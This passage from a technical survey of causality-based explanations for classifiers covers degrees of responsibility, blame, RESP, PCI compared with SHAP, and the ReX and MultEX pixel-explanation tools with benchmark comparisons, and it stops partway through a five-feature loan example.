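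To supply the missing causes, Baron proposes giving users two lists, one of all the causes and one of practical changes they could make. For independent inputs, the full list of causes is the collection of contrastive sets. This list may be very long, so he suggests a searchable database, and he leaves open whether anyone can compute it efficiently. Alex only needs to know whether race belongs to any contrastive set, and by the duality, a single sufficient set that includes race would show that it does.

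Even the complete list can fail to show a difference that matters to him. For Alice, whose bank checked only men's credit, the list would contain one contrastive set, made up of her gender and her credit, and would not show which of the two led to the rejection.

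## Degrees of responsibility for a decision

A complete list of the causes of an image's label may include almost every pixel. In the scan of 12 by 12 dark pixels, each of the 144 pixels lies in a 3 by 3 block that would change the output to "tumour" if brightened, so each pixel is part of a cause of "no tumour". A photograph may contain thousands of such pixels, and we cannot use a yes-or-no definition of cause to determine which of them mattered most.

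### Counting the changes before an event is decisive

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) proposes a score from 0 to 1 for how much an event contributed to an outcome. An event's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other variables we must change before the outcome depends on the event. If the event is not a cause, its responsibility is 0. The paper uses the original 2001 definition of cause, which allows contingencies that set variables to values they did not actually have.

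| Result of the vote | Changes before one winning vote is decisive | Responsibility of each winning vote |
|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 |
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 |
| 1001–0 | 500 | 1/501 |

In the 11–0 vote, no voter passes the but-for test. If five of them had voted the other way, the result would have been 6–5, and any of the remaining six could have reversed it. Votes for the loser have responsibility 0. The scores add up to 6 in the 6–5 vote and 11/6 in the 11–0 vote, so they are not shares of a fixed total.

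In the spam message, "prize" and "winner" each have responsibility 1/2 and the link has 0. Each pixel of the tumour-free scan has responsibility 1/9, because eight other pixels have to turn bright before it becomes decisive. Pixel responsibility maps are meant to approximate this score.

A pixel in the corner of the scan belongs to one 3 by 3 block and a pixel near the centre belongs to nine, yet both have responsibility 1/9. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) criticises the measure for ignoring this kind of difference. In its example, players 1 and 3 can together bring about an outcome, and so can players 2 and 3. All three have responsibility 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both pairs. The paper's alternative builds on the Shapley value, which averages what each player adds over all the orders in which the players could join. Here the ordinary Shapley value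 is 2/3 for player 3 and 1/6 for each of the others. The paper notes that responsibility is for comparing different models, such as a close vote and a landslide, while its alternative is for comparing players within one model.

The score for Suzy's throw depends on which contingencies we allow. Chockler and Halpern give her throw 1/2 and Billy's 0, because we have to change one variable, Billy's throw, before hers is decisive. But their definition counts only variables that we change from their actual values. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit, her throw is decisive without any such change, so its responsibility is 1. To get 1/2, we have to exclude this contingency as unreasonable, on the grounds that Billy never misses. They discuss such a restriction, but under the modified definition, her throw is a cause only if we allow this contingency.

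### Blame when the facts are uncertain

Responsibility assumes that we know what happened and how the outcome came about. Chockler and Halpern define blame for cases where someone does not know this. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, states it as the expected degree of responsibility over the situations that the person considers possible:

blame = Σ Pr(*M*, *u*) × responsibility in (*M*, *u*)

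In Chockler and Halpern's example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One rifle has live bullets, the others have blanks, and nobody knows which is live. The marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has blame 1/10. A doctor whose drug kills a patient may have responsibility 1 but little blame if he could not have known about the side effect. Chockler and Halpern add that blame may depend on the probabilities he should have had, rather than the ones he did have. Neither score is a moral judgement, since both ignore intentions and the other options a person had.

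For a classifier, the uncertain person could be someone who knows only that the filter caught a message containing "prize". Suppose a tenth of such messages also contain "winner". "Prize" has responsibility 1/2 in those messages and 1 in the rest, so its expected responsibility is 0.95. Its average effect was 0.9, because removing "prize" has no effect when both words are present.

### Averaging over the values a feature could have had

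Responsibility can be misleading when a feature has many possible values, because a feature has responsibility 1 if changing it to just one of those values changes the outcome. *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (Bertossi, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank clerk who searches millions of records for a customer identical to a rejected applicant except in one respect. He finds one who was born in Luxembourg and got the loan. Birthplace therefore has responsibility 1, but it is a poor explanation, since the bank rejected nearly everyone else who differed from the applicant only in birthplace.

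Their score, RESP, averages over the feature's possible values:

RESP(*e*, *F*, Γ, *w*) = (*L*(*e*′) − E[*L*(*e*″)]) / (1 + |Γ|)

Here *e* is the application, and *L* is 1 for a rejection and 0 for an approval. We first change the features in Γ to the values *w* to get *e*′, which the bank must still reject. We then draw a new value for the feature *F* at random from the population to get *e*″. The numerator is the chance that the bank approves *e*″. We start with no contingency and enlarge Γ only until the score is above zero. If several settings *w* work, we take the one with the highest score.

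Suppose a bank approves anyone born in Luxembourg, and anyone aged 35 or over with few recent credit inquiries. It rejects a 30-year-old who was born elsewhere and has many inquiries. The three features are independent of one another.

| Feature | Value that would help | Share of customers with it | Responsibility | RESP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| birthplace | Luxembourg | 0.1% | 1 | 0.001 |
| inquiries | few | 80% | 1/2 | 0.4 |
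| age | 35 or over | 50% | 1/2 | 0.25 |

Changing the number of inquiries alone does not lead to an approval, so we first raise the age to 35. A random number of inquiries then leads to an approval 80 percent of the time, and dividing 0.8 by 2 gives a RESP score of 0.4. Birthplace ranks last by RESP score but first by plain responsibility.

Because the search stops at the smallest contingency, adding a way for a feature to change the decision can, oddly, make that feature look almost irrelevant. Suppose one customer in a thousand has a sealed credit file, which counts as a third value for inquiries, and the bank approves all such customers. Changing the inquiries alone now has a 0.1 percent chance of getting the loan, so the search stops there, and the score for inquiries falls from 0.4 to 0.001.

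RESP also takes the best setting of the contingency instead of averaging over settings. *Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* (2020) describes a feature with responsibility 1/2 even though only one of the many possible values of a second feature makes it decisive, and RESP does not correct for this. In the loan example, inquiries would still score 0.4 if only one customer in a thousand were 35 or over.

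We also have to choose the population. Bertossi and colleagues show that RESP is meaningless if we use only the customers in a dataset, because few of them match the applicant in every feature but one. They therefore draw each feature independently, which ignores correlations between features. On a credit risk problem, they find RESP very close to an explanation designed around the model's internals.

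### Inputs as faulty parts

*Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) connects responsibility with Reiter's theory of diagnosis, which also underlies the duality of sufficient and contrastive sets. Diagnosis starts from a system that violates its specification. A diagnosis is a set of parts such that assuming they are faulty makes the specification consistent with the observed behaviour.

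In Bertossi's example, an AND gate feeds an OR gate. The OR gate's other input is 1, so the circuit should output 1, but it outputs 0. Assuming that the OR gate is faulty removes the contradiction, but assuming that only the AND gate is faulty does not, so the OR gate is the only minimal diagnosis. Bertossi states that a part is an actual cause of the fault exactly when it belongs to a minimal diagnosis, and that the rest of the diagnosis is its contingency. A cause's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest such diagnosis that contains it. The OR gate therefore has responsibility 1, and the AND gate, which is not a cause, has responsibility 0.

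To explain a classifier, he assumes that the classifier works correctly and treats the inputs as the possibly faulty parts. He then pretends to have expected the opposite label and asks which inputs would have to be "wrong". When each input has two possible values, the minimal diagnoses are the contrastive sets. The connection to diagnosis therefore adds no new causes, but it lets us find causes with existing diagnosis algorithms and gives engineers a way to rank the suspected parts. An earlier version had already produced algorithms and complexity results for explaining the answers to database queries.

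The match between causes and diagnoses requires that a diagnosis remain a diagnosis when faulty parts are added to it. Classifiers do not always meet this condition. Suppose an alarm has three switches, A, B and C, all off. It sounds only if B is on and C is off, or if all three are on. Turning on B and C leaves it silent, and then turning on A makes it sound. By Bertossi's definition of a contingency, the position of A therefore has responsibility 1/3 for the silence. But turning on B alone also makes the alarm sound, so A belongs to no minimal diagnosis, and under the modified definition it is not part of any cause. Bertossi notes that his model of a classifier lacks the property he assumed for circuits, but he does not work out how this affects the scores.

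### Sampling causes, values and contingencies

None of these scores distinguishes Alice's gender from her credit when we apply it to the inputs alone. Each feature becomes decisive only after we change the other, so each has responsibility 1/2. RESP gives both 0.25 if half the applicants are men and half have good credit. *Score-Based Explanations in Data Management and Machine Learning* (2020) counts it as an advantage that RESP needs no access to the inside of a classifier, but here the two features differ inside the classifier, which never checked Alice's credit.

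The averaged score of Urbaniak and colleagues, which they call probabilistic causal impact (PCI), uses such internal variables. To score one variable, a computer repeats these steps:

1. Draw values for the random factors in the causal model.
2. Draw a set of candidate causes that includes the variable, and a set of other variables to hold at their actual values.
3. Draw alternative values for the candidates. If the values are continuous, leave out those too close to the actual ones.
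4. Run the model twice with the same random factors, once with the candidates at their actual values and once at the alternatives.
5. Score 1 if the first run gives the actual outcome and the second does not, and 0 otherwise.

The result is the average score times the probability that a randomly drawn set of candidates includes the variable.

The paper applies this to a less strict version of Alice's bank, which checks the credit of 90 percent of men and 20 percent of women and rejects everyone it does not check. Men who pass always get the loan, women who pass get it 90 percent of the time, and men who fail get it 5 percent of the time. In the most likely case, with probability 0.7, the bank does not check Alice but would have if she had been a man. The table shows her chance of a loan there under the six equally likely draws.

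| Changed | Nothing held fixed | "No failed check" held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| gender | 0.05 | 1 |
| credit | 0 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The middle row shows why her gender scores higher than her credit. Over all cases, these steps give 0.394 for gender and 0.298 for credit. Urbaniak and colleagues also rank gender above credit, but they report 0.263 and 0.199 because their worked calculation multiplies by the two-thirds chance of inclusion twice. Their algorithm multiplies by it only once.

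PCI equals Pearl's probability of necessity and sufficiency when there is one candidate cause with two values, nothing is held fixed and the outcome is yes-or-no. Pearl's quantity is the probability that the outcome would occur with the cause and not without it. PCI passed all ten checks that compared it with actual causation on an artificial model combining overdetermination, preemption and an irrelevant variable.

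They also tested a version that checks only necessity on increasingly large variants of the rock-throwing story, allowing an hour of computing time for each size. Exact search ran out of time at about 17 variables, while sampling continued to between 73 and 145, depending on the settings. Their paper gives two different figures, 60 and 89 variables, for the size up to which at least 85 percent of the attributions were correct. Both are well above the limit of exact search but far below the size of an image classifier. They also ran PCI on a commercial valuation model trained on millions of data points. Nobody knows the right answer for that model, so the test shows only that the method can run at this scale.

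### Why Shapley values rank Alice's credit first

SHAP applies the Shapley value to a classifier's features. We reveal an applicant's features one at a time, record how much each changes the expected output, and average each feature's changes over all orders. At Alice's bank, the average applicant has a 28.1 percent chance of a loan.

| Order | Change due to gender | Change due to credit |
|---|---|---|
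| gender first | 28.1% to 9% | 9% to 0% |
| credit first | 2.25% to 0% | 28.1% to 2.25% |
| average fall | 10.7 points | 17.4 points |

SHAP therefore ranks her credit above her gender, and PCI ranks them the other way round. SHAP's values add up to 28.1 points and correctly show how much of the difference between Alice's chances and the average applicant's each feature accounts for. Most of SHAP's value for credit comes from the second row, which compares applicants of both genders. PCI measures how often changing a feature would have overturned Alice's own rejection, given what the bank did and did not check. An auditor who wants to know what the bank's model relies on could use SHAP, but Alice needs PCI if she wants to contest the decision.

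Bertossi and colleagues prove that the SHAP term in which every other feature is already known equals RESP without a contingency, divided by the number of features. SHAP's other terms average over people who differ from the applicant in more than one feature.

The comparison with PCI is not quite fair, because PCI could use the failed check and SHAP could not. Urbaniak and colleagues therefore added the check to SHAP as a third feature. Ordinary SHAP was then undefined, because it gave weight to an impossible applicant with good credit and a failed check. A causal version of SHAP, which replaces observation with intervention, assigned 0.176 to Alice's credit and 0.097 to her gender. The causal version was also undefined for Bob, a man who failed the check.

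## Finding the pixels that explain an image classification

The sampling method of Urbaniak and colleagues handled at most 145 variables, but a 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels. Finding the causes of an image's label therefore requires a simpler causal model and a search that skips most possibilities. Chockler and colleagues built both into ReX, an open-source tool that uses only the label a network gives each picture.

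ReX grew out of work on partly hidden objects, such as a bus split into two visible pieces by a person walking in front of it. Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021) reported in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers* that existing tools performed poorly on such pictures. They created a collection called Photo Bombing by covering parts of the objects in ordinary photographs, and counted it against an explanation if it overlapped the cover. They published the work later that year as *Explanations for Occluded Images*.

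### One variable per pixel

ReX uses the mask model introduced earlier, in which visible pixels have the value 1, masked pixels have the value 0, and the output *O* is 1 if the label stays the same. Let *u*₁ be the context in which every pixel is visible, and *u*₀ the context in which every pixel is masked. A set of pixels *V* explains the label if two conditions hold:

- EXIM1: (*M*, *u*₀) ⊨ [*V* ← 1](*O* = 1).
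- EXIM2: no strict subset of *V* satisfies EXIM1.

Showing only *V* on a blank background restores the label, and no smaller part of *V* does. *V* is a sufficient set for a single alternative, in which all the other pixels are masked at once.

Chockler and colleagues prove that *V* meets the two conditions exactly when *V* being masked is an actual cause of *O* = 0 in *u*₀ under the modified definition. The proof assumes that the network does not give the blank image the original label. Since no pixel affects another, contingencies make no difference, so AC2 requires only that revealing *V* restores the label, which is EXIM1. AC3 then becomes EXIM2.

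The theorem takes the blank image as the actual situation, so *V* is a cause of the blank image not being labeled "bus", which is different from being a cause of the photograph's label. In *u*₁, the actual causes of the photograph's label are the contrastive sets, which are the minimal sets of pixels whose masking removes that label.

Halpern's definition of explanation is also stricter than EXIM1, because *V* has to produce the label in every context in *K*. If *K* contains every partial masking of the photograph, *V* must preserve the label whichever other pixels are visible. Kelly and Chockler (2025) prove in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* that the minimal sets with this property are the explanations in Halpern's sense. ReX checks only the masking that hides all the other pixels.

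Even this weaker definition is hard to check exactly. Checking EXIM1 takes one run of the network, but checking EXIM2 may require testing every subset of *V*. Chockler and colleagues prove that the problem is co-NP-complete, which is somewhat easier than the D₁ᴾ-complete problem for sets of events in general. Their proof uses a network that outputs *O* = 1 if either a logical formula over the pixels is true or all the pixels are visible, but not both. The whole picture then meets both conditions if and only if the formula has no solution, and checking that is the standard co-NP-complete problem.

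### From four regions to a ranked list of pixels

ReX avoids the exact problem by ranking the pixels first and choosing a set from the ranking afterwards:

1. Cut the picture at random into four rectangular regions.
2. Run the network on every combination of visible regions. There are 15 with at least one region visible, and one of these is the original picture, which leaves 14 to test.
3. Find the minimal combinations, which restore the label although no smaller part of them does. Give each region a responsibility of 1 divided by the number of regions in the smallest minimal combination that contains it, or 0 if there is none.
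4. Cut the regions of a successful combination into four again, and repeat steps 2 and 3. If the combination has several regions, refine one at a time and keep the others visible.
5. Stop when the regions have fewer than ten pixels, or when all four have the same responsibility.
6. Start again from a new random cut, 20 times by default. Share each region's responsibility equally among its pixels and average the results.
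7. On a blank background, add pixels in order of responsibility until the label returns.

By default, step 4 refines only the smallest successful combination.

Step 3 follows the definition and worked example in the 2026 article. The article's pseudocode still uses the 2021 paper's formula, 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the number of other regions we must mask before masking this one removes the label. If the label needs two regions together, each scores 1/2 by the definition but 1 by the pseudocode, because masking either one removes the label. If region A alone is enough for the label, and so are B and C together, the definition ranks A first, while the pseudocode gives all three 1/2.

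### A grid of sixteen pixels

Suppose a picture has 4 by 4 pixels, numbered 1 to 16 from left to right and top to bottom. The network labels it "bus" if pixel 2, part of a window, and pixel 14, part of a wheel, are both visible. ReX happens to start by cutting the picture into four squares of 2 by 2 pixels.

| Visible quarters | Number of combinations | Label |
|---|---|---|
| any one quarter | 4 | other |
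| top left and bottom left | 1 | bus |
| any other pair | 5 | other |
| top left, bottom left and one more | 2 | bus |
| any other three | 2 | other |

The two left quarters form the smallest successful combination, so each has responsibility 1/2 and the right quarters have 0. ReX then cuts the top left quarter into single pixels (ignoring the ten-pixel limit) and keeps the bottom left quarter visible. Pixel 2 is enough to restore the label, so it gets responsibility 1, and pixels 1, 5 and 6 get 0. When ReX refines the bottom left quarter with the top left visible, it singles out pixel 14 in the same way. It then adds pixels 2 and 14 to a blank picture, and the label returns. The whole search takes 44 runs of the network, compared with 65,536 to test every possible masking.

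Now suppose that pixels 3 and 15 together are also enough for "bus". Masking any one quarter leaves the label unchanged, so someone who masked one quarter at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. ReX tests combinations of quarters and finds that the left half and the right half are each sufficient. The theory improves on simple masking because it counts redundant evidence as a cause, which gives the program a reason to search for it.

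But all four quarters now have responsibility 1/2, so ReX stops refining this cut. A new cut between the first and second columns puts pixels 2 and 3 in one region and 14 and 15 in another, and refinement can then reach all four pixels. If the final ranking starts with 2, 3 and 14, ReX returns these three pixels, although 2 and 14 are enough.

### Cost and guarantees

ReX's final set of pixels always restores the label on a blank background, because ReX checks this by running the network. The responsibilities of the four regions are exact for a given cut, but the pixel ranking is approximate because it depends on which cuts ReX happens to make. The ranking also assumes that the most responsible pixels lie in the most responsible regions. Chockler and colleagues concede that this assumption could fail, especially for images altered to fool a network, but they report no such case in practice.

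The final set may contain unnecessary pixels, as in the grid, and the paper proves no bound on how many. It describes the sets as very close to minimal on real images, but its evidence is that they are small. Without an exact minimum to compare them with, their size doesn't show how close to minimal they are.

The number of network runs is of order 2ˢ*nN*, where *s* is the number of regions per cut, *n* the number of pixels and *N* the number of initial cuts. It grows in proportion to the number of pixels, whereas the number of possible maskings doubles with each added pixel. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels and 20 initial cuts, the formula gives about 16 million runs. In practice ReX takes about six seconds per image because it discards most regions early.

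More cuts give a more detailed map, as Chockler and colleagues show using a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of its middle. The map is crude after one cut, but after 100 it has a high peak at the rear tyre and a lower one on the other side of the person. The rear tyre alone is enough for the label "bus", while the front tyre needs a small piece of the rear one as well.

### Comparison with other methods

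Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with eight other methods on ResNet-50, on a newer convolutional network called ConvNeXt, and on a transformer called ViT. They used four sets of photographs:

- a reduced version of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs
- VOC2012 and ECSSD, which come with outlines of the objects drawn by people
- a Photo Bombing set with black patches, placed so that the network's label stayed the same

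Some of the rival methods use only the network's outputs, as ReX does. These include LIME, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP) and RISE, which masks random parts of the image and scores each pixel by the average output when that pixel is visible. Others need access to the network's internals. Grad-CAM traces the label's score back to the final convolutional layer, while integrated gradients and GradientSHAP use the output's sensitivity to each pixel.

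The competing methods don't compute a sufficient set of pixels, so to compare sizes, Chockler and colleagues added pixels in the order each method ranked them, highest first, until the classifier gave the original label again. The table shows the average share of the image this required on ImageNet.

| Method | What it needs | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | outputs | 3.3% | 2.9% | 16.9% |
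| LIME | outputs | 6.5% | 4.9% | 22.5% |
| RISE | outputs | 10.3% | 6.2% | 33.6% |
| KernelSHAP | outputs | 66.9% | 43.6% | 54.8% |
| Grad-CAM | internal layers | 4.9% | 3.4% | 62.8% |
| GradientSHAP | gradients | 28.6% | 13.9% | 38.7% |
| Integrated gradients | gradients | 40.6% | 34.1% | 47.1% |

ReX had the smallest sets for all twelve pairs of network and dataset, so on this measure a method that uses only a network's outputs beat methods that use its internals. The usual figure of 3 to 5 percent of the image applies only to the two convolutional networks; for ViT, ReX's sets covered 14 to 22 percent. Grad-CAM came close to ReX on the convolutional networks but failed on ViT, perhaps because it was designed for convolutional layers.

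The measure also favours ReX because ReX ranks pixels by how few regions restore the label, while the other methods rank them for other purposes. The size of a minimal sufficient set depends on the network as well as the method. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) found in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* that these sets differ in size and position between network designs, and that they are larger for misclassified images.

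Other measures gave more mixed results:

- **Insertion.** ReX had the best score for seven of the twelve pairs, but LIME beat it on every dataset with ViT. The scores are relative to the network's confidence in the full image and can exceed 1, because some partial images get a higher confidence than the whole.
- **Patches.** Between 96 and 97 percent of ReX's pixels lay outside the black patches, compared with 85 to 92 percent for the rivals.
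- **Outlines.** On VOC2012, 55 to 64 percent of ReX's pixels lay inside the outline of the object, and no rival exceeded 36 percent. On ECSSD, some other method did better than ReX with each network.

Chockler and colleagues do not explain why the share inside the outline rises so sharply from VOC2012 to ECSSD for most rivals but hardly changes for ReX. The outline is also a doubtful standard, because if a network recognises a boat by the water around it, a correct explanation lies outside the boat. Chockler and colleagues argue that a good explanation should reveal the information a network uses even when people find it unintuitive.

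ReX never had the best deletion score, where lower is supposed to be better. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, it scored 0.34, while GradientSHAP scored 0.10. Chockler and colleagues reply that the test relies on the assumption that an image has only one explanation. Their example is a starfish photograph with four separate sufficient sets of pixels, for which ReX scored 0.97 on insertion and 0.32 on deletion. Removing one set leaves three others that still produce the label.

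The duality between sufficient and contrastive sets supports part of this reply. A ranking does well on insertion if it begins with one complete sufficient set, such as a single arm of the starfish. To do well on deletion, it has to begin with a contrastive set, whose removal damages all four arms at once, so one ranking cannot always do well on both. But this also makes deletion a reasonable test of what the label in the full photograph depends on, a question ReX's definition does not address.

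The difference in speed was small. Grad-CAM produced its map almost instantly, while LIME and ReX took about four seconds. Including the time needed to extract a sufficient set, Grad-CAM took about four seconds and ReX about six.

### Several explanations for one photograph

A person could recognise a peacock from several different parts of a photograph. In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) argue that there is no reason to assume a network is different, and that a tool that returns only one sufficient set of pixels may miss errors that the other sets would reveal.

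An image can have very many minimal sufficient sets. Suppose a network labels a picture "green" if at least half its pixels are green, and it is given a picture that is entirely green. Any half of the pixels is then a minimal sufficient set, so a 16-pixel picture has 12,870 of them. By Sperner's theorem, this is the largest number possible for 16 pixels, because no minimal set can contain another. But at most two of these sets can be disjoint, so the number of disjoint sets is a better measure of how much separate evidence an image contains.

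Their tool, MultEX, searches for such sets using ReX's responsibility map. MultEX places a circular "searchlight" at a random position and shows the network only the pixels under it. If the network does not return the original label, MultEX widens the circle a few times, then moves it towards an area of higher average responsibility and resets its size. Once the network returns the label, MultEX keeps only as many of the highest-ranked pixels in the circle as are needed to produce that label. It repeats this with other searchlights, then selects as many of the resulting sets as it can without exceeding a chosen limit on overlap.

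The table gives results for about 3,900 ImageNet photographs, with no overlap allowed. The percentages follow from the counts in the paper.

| Network | Two or more disjoint sets | Most common number | Two or more, each with at least 90% of the original confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 3 | 48% |
| ConvNeXt | 98% | 5 | 13% |
| ViT | 31% | 1 | 5% |

These figures are probably underestimates because the search can miss sets, especially sets made up of separate pieces. They still support Mueller's expectation that redundant causes are common in neural networks, at least among the inputs of convolutional ones. The last column shows that much of the redundancy concerns only which label comes first. ConvNeXt needs many pixels to assign a label high confidence, even though it needs few to rank that label first.

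An earlier tool, SAG, divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid of squares and accepts a set of squares if the original label's confidence is above a threshold, even if another label scores higher. With a threshold near zero, the original label scored highest for only about 2 percent of SAG's sets for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. With a threshold of 90 percent of the original confidence, SAG found several sets for 30 percent of the photographs, fewer than MultEX did. At the same threshold, SAG found several sets more often than MultEX did on ConvNeXt and ViT, though the original label did not score highest for all of SAG's sets.

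ResNet-50 labels one photograph of a tennis player "racket", and MultEX found three sufficient sets in it. Two include part of the racket. The third is a piece of the player's shorts, and the network's confidence is slightly higher for it (0.25) than for the other two (about 0.23). A tool that stopped at the first set might have missed the shorts.

### Sufficient, necessary and complete sets

Kelly and Chockler also define sets that start from the full photograph. Their "necessary sets" are the contrastive sets of the mask model, so they are the actual causes of the photograph's label. The name can mislead because an image may have several such sets, and the label can depend on a set without depending on each of its pixels separately.

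A set of pixels is complete if showing only those pixels on a blank background produces the label, masking them removes it, and no smaller part of the set meets both conditions. The definition can also require a minimum confidence. Kelly and Chockler call a complete set 1-complete if it has the same confidence as the original image, and they use the term "adjustment pixels" for the extra pixels that bring the confidence to that level.

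To find a complete set of pixels, the program adds pixels to a blank image in order of responsibility and masks the same pixels in the photograph. It continues until the classifier gives the first image the original label with enough confidence and no longer gives that label to the second. It then adds more pixels until the confidence matches that for the original photograph to four decimal places. The researchers tested this method on ResNet-50, MobileNet and a transformer called Swin, and repeated the tests with pixel rankings from LIME and Grad-CAM.

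| Type of set | ReX ranking | LIME ranking | Grad-CAM ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| sufficient | 4% of the image | 14% | 5% with ResNet-50, 61% with Swin |
| 1-complete | 53% | 54% | 59% |

With ReX's ranking, matching the original confidence takes over ten times as many pixels as restoring the label. With LIME's it takes about four times as many, and with Grad-CAM's on Swin the two numbers are similar. To match the confidence, the program adds pixels in a fixed order until it reaches the original value, so the resulting pixel count is not a minimum. This count is also similar across the three rankings, which suggests that it may depend more on the stopping rule than on which pixels matter most.

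The label the network assigns after masking a complete set can be informative. In a photograph of a colobus monkey, masking the muzzle changes ResNet-50's label to "guenon", another kind of monkey. The muzzle therefore accounts for the choice between the two kinds, while other parts of the picture are enough for the network to recognise a monkey. A sufficient set would not show this, because it does not identify the label the network would otherwise have given.

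### Did the network use these pixels?

Image classifiers are not monotonic, which means that revealing more of a picture can remove a label the network had already given. A small sufficient set of pixels therefore may not be the part of the photograph that the network used. Kelly and colleagues write that such pixels "capture the essence of an image through the lens of the model", which would be a safe conclusion if the classifier were monotonic.

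Kelly and Chockler show this with a photograph that ResNet-50 labels "ladybug". The sufficient set alone gets the same label, but adding a few more pixels from the photograph (their paper gives both 10 and 20 as the number) changes it to "eft", a young newt. Adding the rest of the photograph changes the label back to "ladybug".

A network with three pixels shows how far this can separate a sufficient set from the causes of the label.

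| Visible pixels | Label |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | ladybug |
| A and B | newt |
| A and C | newt |
| B and C | ladybug |
| A | ladybug |
| any other selection | other |

Pixel A alone is sufficient for the label, so it is the smallest explanation by ReX's definition. But masking A in the full picture leaves the label unchanged, while masking either B or C removes it. B and C are therefore each a but-for cause of the label, and A is not part of any cause. Under Halpern's definition, by contrast, B and C together are the only explanation if *K* contains every partial masking, because they guarantee the label whether or not A is visible.

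ReX's definition is not in general equivalent to Halpern's over all partial maskings, as the ladybug photograph shows, although Chockler, Kelly and Kroening treat the two as equivalent. By the duality, a set that keeps the label under every partial masking shares at least one pixel with every necessary set. Kelly and Chockler prove that the same holds for a set tested only on a blank background if the classifier is monotonic. Their program does not guarantee that a set keeps the label under every partial masking either, since it tests only two images at each step.

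Redundancy is a further problem, even for a monotonic classifier. If each of a starfish's four arms is enough for the label, a map that highlights one arm does not show that the network relied on that arm more than on the others. The network may have added up evidence from all four, as when two rocks hit the bottle together, or its response to one arm may have suppressed its response to the rest, as when one rock gets there first. The mask model cannot distinguish these cases because it has no variables between the pixels and the label.

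The network's confidence in a sufficient set can also be very low. ResNet-50 labels one photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6, but its confidence in that label for the sufficient set is only 0.04. The label still ranks first because all the others score even lower. A complete set has a confidence of 0.757, higher than the whole image, and the program needed 82 percent of the image to bring the confidence back down to 0.6. The sufficient set is enough to make "washbasin" the top label against a blank background, but it accounts for little of the network's confidence in the photograph.

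A simple check is to mask the sufficient set in the original photograph and run the network once more. If the label changes, the set contains at least one actual cause. If the label stays the same, the set may still contain part of a cause, because other pixels may be enough to produce the label. For the tennis player, the sufficient set already shows that ResNet-50 can label a piece of shorts "racket", which is a good reason to test it on players without rackets. To find out whether the shorts contributed to the label in this photograph, we would have to mask them together with different parts of the racket and look for a combination where the label changes only if the shorts are masked too.

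## Input features that depend on one another

The features of a loan application affect one another, unlike the pixels of an image. Suppose a bank's network takes a single feature as input, *C*, which is 1 if the applicant has negative cash flow. The network rejects her (*R* = 1) if *C* = 1. Her cash flow depends on *E*, which is 1 if her expenses are high. The equations are *C* = *E* and *R* = *C*.

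If her expenses are high, setting *E* to 0 also sets *C* and *R* to 0. High expenses are therefore a but-for cause of the rejection, although they are not an input to the network. Negative cash flow is also a but-for cause.

This may not explain the network. Suppose a second bank's network takes only expenses as input, so that *R* = *E*. As long as cash flow follows expenses, both banks reject the same people, and high expenses cause the rejection at both. The only causal difference is that *C* is a cause at the first bank but not at the second. If expenses stopped affecting cash flow, *E* would stop being a cause at the first bank, even though the network's weights had not changed.

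The claim about expenses is therefore about both the network and the applicant's finances. She can use it because she can cut her expenses. An engineer who wants to know what the network has learned should leave the link out, since he can feed the network any combination of inputs.

Parafita and Vitrià deliberately explain a classifier's decisions by factors that are not among its inputs. For faces, these factors include age and make-up, while the classifier receives only pixels. Their causal model links the factors to one another. In one illustration, intervening on an object's shape also increases its size. If the prediction then changes, shape counts as a cause even if the classifier responded only to size.

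### What goes wrong if we assume independence

A contrastive set *X* passes AC2 even when the network's inputs affect one another, whatever the links between them are. Taking all the other inputs as the contingency holds them at their actual values, so changing *X* gives the network the same input as changing *X* alone would without the links. The output therefore changes, because *X* is contrastive.

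AC1 also holds, so only AC3 can disqualify *X*, and only if a smaller set within *X* is enough. Every contrastive set therefore contains at least one actual cause. Someone who ignores the links between inputs may report sets that are too large, and may miss causes that work through other inputs, such as the expenses at the first bank.

Suppose a bank rejects (*R* = 1) anyone who has negative cash flow (*C* = 1) or an overdraft (*D* = 1), and an overdraft appears exactly when cash flow is negative. Then *D* = *C* and *R* = max(*C*, *D*). An applicant has both.

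| Intervention | *R* if the inputs are independent | *R* if *D* copies *C* |
|---|---|---|
| *C* ← 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *D* ← 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *C* ← 0 and *D* ← 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the features are assumed to be independent, the cause is the pair {*C*, *D*}. In the causal model, the cause is {*C*} alone, and the overdraft is not part of any cause, just as the relay was not part of one when the main switch controlled it. The pair would make the applicant think she has two problems to fix, but it describes the network better because the network treats the two features exactly alike.

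### A loan model with five features

In *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) find the causes of a network's output when a causal model links the network's inputs. They use the modified definition and binary features. In their main example, a network estimates the risk that an applicant will default, and the bank classes a risk of 0.5 or more as high. Each feature has a background variable *U*, and ⊕ means the feature's value is reversed if *U* is 1.

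| Feature | Equation | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X*₁, high income | *U*₁ | 1 | 0 |
| *X*₂, negative cash flow | (*X*₃ and not *X*₁) ⊕ *U*₂ | 1 | 0 |
| *X*₃, high expenses | *X*₁ ⊕ *U*₃ | 1 | 1 |
| *X*₄, unsecured exposure | (*X*₂ and not *X*₅) ⊕ *U*₄ | 0 | 1 |
| *X*₅, has a guarantor | *U*₅ | 0 | 1 |

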